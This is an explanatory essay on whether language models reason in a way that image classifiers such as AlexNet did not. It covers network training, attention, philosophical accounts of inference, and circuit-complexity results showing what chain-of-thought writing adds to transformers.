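# Do language models reason in a way that image-recognition networks did not, and why did language cause the stronger reaction?

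## What did image-recognition networks do, and what do language models do?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written in advance. Around 2012, networks called image classifiers became good at naming the objects in photographs, and most observers at the time described this as pattern recognition. A decade later, language models, which are networks that produce text, began to hold conversations, solve problems and prove theorems, and people started to ask whether they reason, understand or have minds. Yet engineers build both kinds of network from largely the same parts. We need to look at what each kind does to judge whether language models do something different in kind, and to explain why skill with words moved people more than skill with pictures had.

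### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a bend like the one this function has at zero, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. One run of information from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass.

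A fresh network has random weights and gives useless answers. Training changes the weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who developed the method, compare to knobs on a machine. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. For every weight it then works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

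w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, an algorithm that applies the chain rule from calculus, computes all these derivatives in one pass from the output back to the input. In practice the program averages the derivatives over a small batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Researchers then test the network on examples not used in training.

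Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should detect. Before deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, engineers had to do the hard work of designing those detectors by hand. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, on similar backgrounds, may look almost alike. A good classifier has to ignore the large differences between the Samoyeds and respond to the small ones between the Samoyed and the wolf, and training finds features that do this.

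### AlexNet and a photograph of a leopard

AlexNet, named after Alex Krizhevsky, made the method famous. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of web images that paid workers had labeled. The contest version has 1,000 categories, each with roughly 1,000 pictures.

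Software first shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, cuts out the central square and subtracts the average pixel values of the training set. The network takes a patch of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each an 11-by-11-pixel grid of weights that slides across the image four pixels at a time. At every stop the filter computes a weighted sum using the same weights, so a filter that responds to a diagonal edge will respond to it anywhere in the picture. This sliding operation is a convolution, hence the "convolutional" in the title. After training, most of the filters detected edges and stripes at particular angles, and others detected blobs of colour. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so it makes little difference if the leopard stands slightly further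 to the left.

Four more convolutional layers do the same to the output of the layer before. In networks of this design, according to LeCun and colleagues, early layers typically detect edges, the next ones small arrangements of edges, and later ones parts of objects and then whole objects. After that come two layers of 4,096 units, each of which takes input from everything below it, and a last layer that gives 1,000 scores, one for each label. A function called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to one:

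pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For a photograph of a leopard, the only plausible alternatives among the image-recognition network's top five labels were other kinds of cat. The network stopped once it had labeled the photograph, and it carried nothing over to the next one.

AlexNet had 60 million weights and 650,000 units. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, with about 90 passes through the training set. With so many weights, the network risked memorising the pictures, since choosing one label out of 1,000 supplies only about ten bits of information per image. To reduce this risk, Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained it on random crops and mirror images, and randomly switched off half the units in two layers each time it processed an image. Depth also mattered, as removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about 2%.

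The usual measure in the 2012 ImageNet contest was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among an entry's top five guesses. The winning entry scored 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. The winner averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had extra training on a larger set of images. The single network described above scored 18.2%, which would still have won. The runner-up also combined several classifiers, but they used older, hand-designed image features.

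This was pattern recognition in a fairly literal sense. Krizhevsky and colleagues took the 4,096 numbers that a test image produced in the last hidden layer and looked for the training images with the closest set of numbers. The closest images to an elephant were other elephants, and the closest to a dog were other dogs, in many different poses, although the pictures were generally not close pixel by pixel. Training had produced a measure of similarity based on what pictures showed rather than on how closely their pixels matched, and the label depended on where a new picture fell by that measure. This is much more sophisticated than matching templates, but it still maps an input to an output by learned similarity to earlier examples.

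### A language model and a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "The student chose the class because it was", which it completes with "easy". For simplicity, we can treat each word here as one token. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, which is initially the same wherever the word occurs. Each layer of the network then adjusts the vectors to fit their context.

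Most language models do this with a design called the transformer, and its central part is attention. At each position the layer computes three new vectors from the current one: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, it multiplies that position's query with the keys of the positions up to and including i, and uses softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), and position i receives Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

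(d is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the numbers in a workable range.) At the position of "it", a large weight on "class" brings in information about the class. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and different ones can specialise, for instance in matching verbs to their subjects. AlexNet has no attention operations. Its filters connect the same neighbouring places with the same weights for every picture, whereas attention weights depend on the text.

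After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities. "Easy" might come out high, and so might "interesting" or "required". The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole thing again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 forward passes, each of which has the results of the earlier ones as part of its input. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

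P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The first stage of training a language model, pretraining, uses existing text. At each position, the loss is −log P(the token that came next). AlexNet's training minimised the same quantity, with the correct label in place of the next token. Formally, then, a single forward pass of a language model is a classification, with the vocabulary as its list of labels. Because the next token serves as the correct label, no one has to label the text, and developers can use collections of books, websites and computer code that often run to trillions of words.

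Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training. They first train it on examples of requests with good replies, then use people's rankings of alternative replies to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, go through a further stage of training, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and the training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that led to right answers. The resulting model writes a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before its answer. As of December 2026, the strongest language models available to the public are Anthropic's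 Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. They point out that post-training optimises models for other things besides prediction, and that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. AlexNet illustrates the second point, since its training rewarded only correct labels, yet it developed edge detectors. These points rebut one argument against reasoning in language models, but they do not show that the models reason.

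### What the two share and where they differ

Both systems, then, are layers of weighted sums, both get their weights from the same procedure of error reduction, and in both the useful features come out of the training. The differences are these:

| | AlexNet | A language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | One photograph of fixed size | Text of varying length |
| Result of one forward pass | Probabilities for 1,000 labels | Probabilities for every token in the vocabulary |
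| Source of the right answers | Human labellers | The text itself, then human examples and rankings |
| Amount of training data | 1.2 million images | Often trillions of words |
| Routes between distant parts of the input | Fixed | Set afresh by attention for each input |
| Does output return as input? | No | Yes, after every token |

Working with pictures rather than words no longer requires different machinery, so this list leaves that difference out. Transformers now process images too. Software cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, much as it does with a word. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues described a system that already combined the two, feeding the last hidden layer of an image network into a second network, which wrote captions such as "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park." They also described networks that predicted the next word of a news story and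 had learned very similar vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday. So much weaker ancestors of today's language models already existed when people talked mainly about image recognition.

The last row of the table probably matters most for the question of reasoning. AlexNet has eight layers with weights and must do all its processing of a picture in those eight steps. A language model also has a fixed number of layers, but it runs through them again for each token it writes and can build on its earlier output.

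### What people said networks could not do

Between 2002 and 2019, the usual view among philosophers and the people who built image-recognition networks was that these networks recognised things but did not reason. This view reflects an old division within AI. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast a logic-inspired tradition, which treats step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence and tries to program it with explicit rules and symbols, with a brain-inspired tradition that puts learning from data first. To anyone in the logic-inspired tradition, a network without rules or symbols did not seem like the kind of system that could reason.

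Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, quotes two philosophers who wrote before AlexNet. Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that the successes of connectionism (the older name for the neural-network approach to the mind) were limited, "mostly being confined to various forms of pattern recognition", and that there were principled reasons why such models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. In 2010 Richard Samuels saw "no remotely plausible connectionist accounts of human reasoning". Carruthers's claim is stronger, since Samuels was reporting a gap in the theories of the time rather than an obstacle in principle. A machine that reasons well would not by itself fill that gap, since it might reason differently from people. Rothschild thinks nobody can dismiss connectionism in this way now that language models exist.

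The point about single examples had some staying power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still carried a version of it in 2014, two years after AlexNet. An animal that gets sick from a food will never eat it again, and backpropagation was "far from explaining" how one event could teach so much. Given that AlexNet went through its 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, this was a reasonable thing to say. (Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is at least a different situation.)

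The builders of these networks were more hopeful. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that networks performed the fast, "intuitive" sort of inference behind everyday common sense. They also mentioned early experiments with reasoning, including a network with an added memory that could answer where Frodo was after being given a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*. But they ended by saying that major progress would come from systems that combined learned representations with complex reasoning, which implies that the systems of 2015 mostly lacked such reasoning.

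A year later, Andrew Ng, who then led a team at the Chinese company Baidu, offered business readers a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He said that nearly all recent progress came from systems that take an input A and quickly give a simple response B, and that human intelligence does much more than that. AlexNet fits this description. A language model fits it when producing a single token, but it is less clear that the description holds for a page of text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

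Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), was blunter, calling deep learning as people mainly used it "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns". Bengio, one of the field's founders, made a similar point at its largest conference in December 2019. His talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, borrowed a distinction from psychology between System 1, which is fast, intuitive and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, sequential and conscious and does the planning and reasoning. His slide put "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. He said deep learning still lacked, among other things, the ability to recombine familiar concepts in ways that never occurred in the training data.

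All of these are judgements about the networks of their day, and Ng explicitly left room for a breakthrough. Bengio also said what he thought would help. He named attention as a key ingredient for System 2 in the abstract of his talk, and his slides already listed transformers among the best systems for processing language. He also wanted other things, such as networks made of separate modules and training that would pick out causes and effects. The language models that came next used attention but mostly did not adopt his other proposals.

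## What would count as a difference in kind?

The claim that language models differ in kind from image classifiers could mean several things. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler worked out a way to separate these meanings in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). He was asking how humans differ from other animals, but his distinctions work just as well for two kinds of network.

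### Degree, threshold and gap

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, like a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. According to Adler (1966), in *The continuity of nature*, we can tell these apart because something intermediate is always possible between two things that differ in degree but not between two that differ in kind. This test also identifies differences in kind that are only apparent. If we black out a few bands of a rainbow, the remaining colours look like separate groups only because some shades are missing. Adler thought Darwin saw species this way, as groups that look separate because the varieties between them died out.

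A real difference in kind is superficial, in Adler's terms, if an underlying difference of degree explains it. His example is ice, water and vapour. We can walk on the first, swim in the second and inhale the third, as he put it in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), but all three consist of the same molecules moving in different ways. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a commentary on the 1967 book, explains that the two things lie on opposite sides of a critical threshold on one continuous scale. A superficial difference can still be important, as the difference between ice and water is to someone who wants to walk across a lake. A difference in kind is radical if no such threshold explains it. Adler believed that human thought differed radically from animal thought because concepts required something immaterial. He was reluctant to give any other example, since he expected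 that someone would find a difference of degree underneath it.

AlexNet and a language model differ in degree in many ways, for instance in how much data they learned from. They also differ in kind by Adler's definition, because a language model's output returns as input and AlexNet's does not. But the definition makes such differences cheap. A single property is enough, and Economos pointed out that a man with two arms would differ in kind from a man with one. She added that a radical difference seemed to hold between any two physical objects, since no two have the same position in space and time, unless Adler limited the properties that count. For our question the property that counts is reasoning, which gives three possible claims:

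- AlexNet already reasons a little, and language models reason more (a difference of degree).
- AlexNet does not reason at all, and language models do, because larger amounts of what AlexNet already had took them past a threshold (a superficial difference in kind).
- Language models reason, and no amount of what AlexNet had could explain it (a radical difference in kind).

Attention and the feedback of output into input are new arrangements rather than larger amounts of something, so they do not fit this list neatly. But they are still arrangements of weighted sums, and engineers can list everything they added. A radical difference in Adler's sense, which would require something outside the physical machinery, is not a serious candidate. The gap may also be narrower than it looks. Someone who heard about AlexNet and then, a decade later, about a chatbot missed the intermediate steps, such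 as the caption-writing networks of 2015.

In *Man and machine* (1966), Adler said that computer technologists were wrong to see understanding in a machine's pattern recognition. A rat can learn to respond to triangles, and a machine can sort them, without either understanding what a triangle is. He would presumably have said the same of AlexNet. But in *The difference it makes* (1966), he accepted that if a machine could hold a conversation in ordinary English, the difference between humans and other animals would turn out to be superficial. According to Millière and Buckner, language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. If short conversations were enough for Adler, he would probably have had to concede this. But he used conversation only as evidence of conceptual thought, which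 leaves open what a machine has to do to count as reasoning. Philosophers' answers range from very strict to very loose.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

We can apply each answer to the same three examples. In the two from Millière and Buckner, an image classifier turns an array of pixels into the label DOG, and a language model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". We add an argument in made-up words: "If the blorp is zin, then the fep is dax. The blorp is zin. So the fep is dax." This argument has the form called modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q), which is valid whatever the words mean.

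Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, has the strictest account. In *What is inference?* (2012), he describes a man who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian holds that this is an inference only if the man draws the conclusion because he takes the premises to support it. This requirement, known as the taking condition, distinguishes inference from one thought setting off another. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the man does not believe it on the basis of the first.

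To qualify, AlexNet would have to hold beliefs about the photograph and treat them as reasons for believing that it shows a dog. A language model would have to believe that the blorp is zin, appreciate that this and the conditional together support the conclusion, and draw it for that reason. Writing "so" in the right place would not be enough, because a model could have learned that the word usually goes there. Boghossian also requires that we can hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly, and he excludes all machines on this ground. He says we might, at best, hold their designers, builders or users responsible. Both networks therefore fail for a reason that has little to do with what they compute. Even a machine that handled every argument perfectly would fail, so we cannot use his account to tell whether the newer networks do something that the older ones did not.

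Boghossian's requirement that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion may be too strict. It excludes the piping plover, a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. The requirement also fits awkwardly with quick human inferences. Boghossian describes a boy playing hide and seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different one. The boy may not be able to think that his premises support his conclusion. Boghossian answers that in quick inferences the taking is tacit. But if it can be tacit in a child who could not put it into words, we need a further reason to deny it to a machine, and for Boghossian that reason is again responsibility.

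Philosophers have also objected that if we need an inference to see that premises support a conclusion, that inference needs its own taking, and so on without end. Boghossian replies that in the basic cases, we see by intuition that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. *How LLMs Might Think (2026)* considers "bad taking", where someone wrongly takes one claim to support another. If that still counts as taking, a language model's mistakes would not by themselves show that it fails to infer.

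### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, want an account that psychologists can test, so they drop responsibility and consciousness. They define a bare inferential transition as a step from a state A to a state B that meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, meaning that they have parts in the way a sentence does.
2. The system has a built-in rule that leads from anything with A's structure to something with B's structure.
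3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and some ways of cutting it up are wrong ("Bana", "nas a"), whereas we can cut a picture of a banana anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene. The rule must also concern structure rather than subject matter, so a system that always went from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" would follow a rule, but not a logical one. A rule is built in, whether or not the thinker knows it, if the system would make the step whenever it got a suitable input, unless something like a memory limit prevented it.

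Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 experiment as evidence that people make such transitions unconsciously. Participants saw a statement "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. Flashing p for 50 milliseconds, masked before and after so that they were not aware of it, then made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process. An ordinary association between the two should work in both directions, whereas modus ponens runs only from p to q.

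By this standard, the step from pixels to DOG is not an inference, because neither a photograph nor a single label has sentence-like parts. "Curiosity killed the" does have such parts, but its link to "cat" depends on those particular words rather than on a logical rule. To infer the conclusion of the blorp argument, a language model would have to represent the premises in a form that has parts and apply a rule that works on anything of that form. The right answer alone would not show that it had done this. A model's internal vectors are not obviously sentences, and Millière and Buckner regard it as an open question whether the vectors have the required format.

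The occasional wrong answer would not rule a model out either, because psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system has the capacity to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A person with some types of aphasia still knows English but cannot produce a sentence. Success can also mislead, as Millière and Buckner note, because a model may do well on a test whose questions were in its training data, or where some surface feature happens to go with the right answers. Defenders of a model might use the distinction to dismiss every failure as a performance error. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that explanation only if another system interrupted the process or something went wrong at a lower level, such as the neurons. A defender therefore needs evidence of the interruption or lower-level fault that is separate from the wrong answer itself.

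Their account is also rather strict. We seem able to infer that an apple is coloured from the fact that it is red. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this as an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that red things are coloured, and otherwise they call it an association. But the account may be too loose in another respect. A few lines of code could search a text for "If P then Q" and for P, and then print Q. This program would meet the three conditions unless we require its states to be mental, and whether a machine can have mental states is part of the dispute.

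### The same procedure for any content

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, draws a broader distinction that does not require sentence-like parts. A content-specific computation works only for the particular things it is about. The steps to DOG and to "cat" are both of this kind. A non-content-specific computation, such as modus ponens, applies the same procedure whatever the things are. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea describes a basic deep network as trained to have a large set of input–output dispositions, and he considers this a good model of some things people do automatically.

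This distinction concerns how a network gets from the features it detects to a conclusion, not every operation it performs. AlexNet's softmax treats every list of scores the same way, whatever the scores represent, but the network gets from a certain arrangement of ears and fur to DOG through weights it learned from pictures of dogs. To qualify, AlexNet would need a procedure that it could apply equally well to categories it had never learned. Its makers found similar images using a comparison that would work for any picture, but they ran that comparison themselves, outside the network. A language model would need to handle the blorp argument by a method that would work just as well with other words. Attention is at least a plausible way to do this, because it can carry information from one position to another whatever the information is about, and researchers have looked for circuits that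 use it this way.

Non-content-specific computation is too loose a definition of reasoning. A model that had learned to copy whatever follows the word "then" would get the blorp argument right, whatever words we used. But if we changed the second premise to "The blorp is not zin", the model would still print "the fep is dax", which no longer follows. Its procedure is general but isn't reasoning, so a good test should include invalid near-copies of valid arguments. We also shouldn't require every step to be general. Shea holds that human conceptual reasoning uses both content-specific and non-content-specific computation, which would allow someone to infer "coloured" directly from "red" partway through a longer argument.

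### Reasoning without language

Cameron Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for inference, meant to include flexible thinking in animals without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can reason by judging how similar a situation is to others, using something like a mental map or model, and following rules of thumb that work well in its surroundings. Such reasoning needs neither sentence-like representations nor strictly logical rules. To reason in this minimal sense, a language model would have to change its internal vectors using general procedures that respond to structure, rather than merely trigger memorised responses.

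AlexNet comes surprisingly close, since it sorts pictures by a learned measure of similarity and handles dogs it has never seen. But it does nothing further with the result. Boghossian contrasts the plover with a frog that snaps at a metal pellet as if it were a fly, and keeps doing so with each new pellet. Like the frog, a trained AlexNet will repeat the same mistake indefinitely, because it carries nothing over from one picture to the next. A language model can combine a correction given earlier in the conversation with what it learned in training, which is closer to what the plover does. For example, it could do this if we told it partway through the blorp argument that the blorp was not zin after all.

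But if we relax the standard enough to include AlexNet, it is hard to see which classifier we would exclude, and "reasoning" just means sorting things well. Which of Adler's categories applies therefore depends largely on the account we choose. By Boghossian's standard, neither network reasons, so there is no difference to explain. If we follow Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum or Shea, AlexNet's labelling does not qualify as reasoning, but a language model's answers might. That would be a difference in kind, though a superficial one if more of the same ingredients produced it. If the minimum standard is loose enough, AlexNet already does a simple version of what language models do, and the difference is one of degree. The middle accounts are the most useful for comparing the two, because the answer then depends on facts about the networks that researchers can find out.

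### Equal scores from different processes

A simpler approach is to judge systems by their results. By Rothschild's standard, which he admits is low, a system succeeds at general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the domains that people reason about, and does more than memorise. He thinks language models are the only AI systems that meet this standard. But test scores do not always show whether a system has gone beyond memorisation.

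Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), show why with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. (They ask which one understands falling objects, but the same problem arises with reasoning.) LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements and reads off the answer. EQUATION works out

d = ½ g t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air friction, so on one test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. A scientist who goes by scores will prefer LOOK-UP. One who looks inside may prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which the table at best implies. If we test only times that are in the table and objects for which friction is negligible, the two systems can score exactly the same. What separates them then is a time that the table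 lacks, for which LOOK-UP has no answer.

Language models are not look-up tables. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic says that the models interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases sufficiently similar to the training examples, but are bad at extrapolating to cases where training offers little or no support.

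Suppose the table for the falling object lists distances of 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres at one, two and three seconds. Another system, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss, joins these entries with straight lines. For 2.5 seconds it gives about 31.9 metres, close to the formula's 30.6. For six seconds it extends the last line beyond the table and gives 117.6 metres, while the formula gives 176.4. Anyone who tested this system only between one and three seconds might well think it had learned the law.

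It is easy to say which numbers on a line lie outside the table, but for pictures and text the answer depends on how we measure similarity. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every training picture if we compare pixels, but very close by the measure AlexNet learned. The blorp argument is unlike anything in the training text if we compare words, but its logical form is very familiar. A sceptic can therefore call the right answer interpolation, but only by granting that the model measures similarity by logical form, which is already most of what Shea's distinction requires.

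### "It only predicts the next token"

Anyone who rules out reasoning because a model only predicts tokens commits the redescription fallacy and skips all of this. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models work from learned associations and only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation, such as from a wet lawn to rain. Their case is more detailed, and it is a good test of how far Millière and Buckner's objection to the fallacy goes.

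Floridi and colleagues say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because this is the most common way to complete such a sentence in its training data. That seems plausible here, and also for "cat". But "the fep is dax" is also the most probable way to complete the blorp argument, and if the words are new, that phrase can't have been common in earlier text. Calling each answer "the most likely continuation" doesn't explain how the network found it. Floridi and colleagues also say that asking a model to think step by step makes it imitate the way people set out their reasoning, without any real deduction. They may be right, but we would need evidence about the mechanism to know.

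They emphasize that the process is stochastic, meaning it involves chance. In a language model, a forward pass calculates the probabilities of possible tokens, and chance comes in when the program then picks one. An example in their paper shows how much the label "stochastic" depends on what the observer knows. Jones wears a suit on exactly those days when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to an observer, but someone who had seen the coin could predict them perfectly.

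Training is still relevant. If we know that someone built LOOK-UP by storing measurements, we can predict fairly well where it will fail, and Millière and Buckner accept that a model's data and objective plausibly limit what it can learn. Floridi and colleagues also argue that a model generates possible explanations but does not check them against the world. This is more than redescription, because it concerns what the system does and people can test it. It applies to a model working alone, as they acknowledge, and less to one that can run a program and read the result.

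### Reasoning as a form of pattern matching

Some people reject the distinction we have drawn so far between pattern matching and reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason (2025)* argues that what people call reasoning in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty, and proposes measuring how well models do such inference. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* proposes that, in minds generally, there is plausibly a continuum between one state merely causing another and a person consciously drawing a conclusion in words.

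If this is correct, someone who sees that the blorp argument is valid is recognising a familiar form in unfamiliar words, much as AlexNet recognises a dog in an unfamiliar pose. The patterns differ in how much can change while they still apply. "Cat" depends on a particular phrase, DOG still applies when the pose and background change, and modus ponens still applies when every word except "if" and "then" is replaced. AlexNet and language models would then differ in degree, unless there is a threshold on this scale.

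Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is a sharp divide between inference and association, because the two change in different ways. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that the yellow ones were an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An association does not respond to reasons. If a person has come to associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun, learning that the two are unrelated will not break the link. Breaking it takes repeated exposure to one without the other. A defender of the continuum could reply that these are two ends of a scale and look for cases in the middle. The two views also lead us to expect different mistakes. If reasoning is pattern matching, both people and models should do worse when an argument keeps its form but its content becomes strange, whereas a built-in rule should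 work equally well on familiar and strange content unless something interferes with it.

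## What does writing out intermediate steps add?

A language model can go through its layers again for every token it writes, while AlexNet goes through its layers only once per image. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which extra problems a transformer could solve this way. The evidence is much less clear on the separate question of whether the text a trained model writes is really its reasoning.

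### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time. Which cup ends up in position 4?

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 5 | B E D A C |
| 2 and 4 | B A D E C |

The answer is E. A language model that writes out the right-hand column needs only the previous row and the next swap to produce each new row, and attention can retrieve both. Each row takes the same small amount of work, however long the list is.

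If the model has to answer immediately, it cannot work down the list at one swap per layer, because a long enough list has more swaps than the model has layers. It also cannot just count how often each pair of positions comes up, because the order of the swaps matters. But it could combine neighbouring swaps. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 2 and 5 amounts to a single rearrangement of the row, and so does every later pair of swaps. If the model keeps combining the results in pairs, it can combine 1,024 swaps in ten rounds and about a million in twenty. A model with a hundred layers could in principle handle very long lists this way. Still, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list unless there is a better method, and the theory is about whether there is one.

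### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple parts called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest route through it, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Theorists sort problems into classes by how the depth and the number of gates have to grow as the input gets longer. In each class below, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

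- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. These circuits cannot tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s.
- TC0 also has fixed depth but adds the majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. This gate resembles a unit in a neural network, which adds up its inputs and responds if the sum is large enough.
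- NC1 lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Combining swaps in pairs is a computation of this kind.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

AC0 lies inside TC0, TC0 inside NC1, and NC1 inside P. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that answer at once inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how this changes with the number of tokens that the model writes first:

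| Tokens written first, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more: problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A machine with a fixed number of states can track the cups because the row has only 5! = 120 possible arrangements, and every swap turns one into another. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that writing helps by showing how to set up a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one written token for each step of the machine. This transformer is somewhat idealised. Its numbers gain a few bits as the text gets longer, enough to keep track of positions. It divides its attention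 equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and it can rescale chosen parts of a vector, where a standard model rescales the whole vector. The upper limits in the table do not need the last two assumptions. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) has since shown that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve additional problems.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give a different construction that makes it easier to see why writing helps. The model can simulate any circuit by writing down the output of one gate at a time. At each step, attention fetches the gate's inputs, which are either in the question or already written down, and the rest of the network computes the output. The model needs about as many tokens as the circuit has gates, and the circuit's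 depth no longer matters, because each written result is available to the bottom layer again. The construction allows a different transformer for each input length, so it does not give one model that works for all lengths. They also explain why a very short text adds so little. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can make only 1,024 different texts, and a wide enough circuit can try all of them at once.

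Whether this limit is proved depends on how precisely the model stores numbers. If every number has a fixed number of bits, as in real systems, Li and colleagues show that one pass can solve only problems in AC0. The cup problem has been proved not to be in AC0, so the limit is certain for these models. It applies only to lists that are long enough, and the theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail. If the number of bits grows slowly with the length of the text, one pass may reach TC0, and the limit then depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the cup problem is as hard as anything in NC1, since we can translate every problem in that class into a list of rearrangements of five things. Solving the cup problem in TC0 would therefore make the two classes equal.

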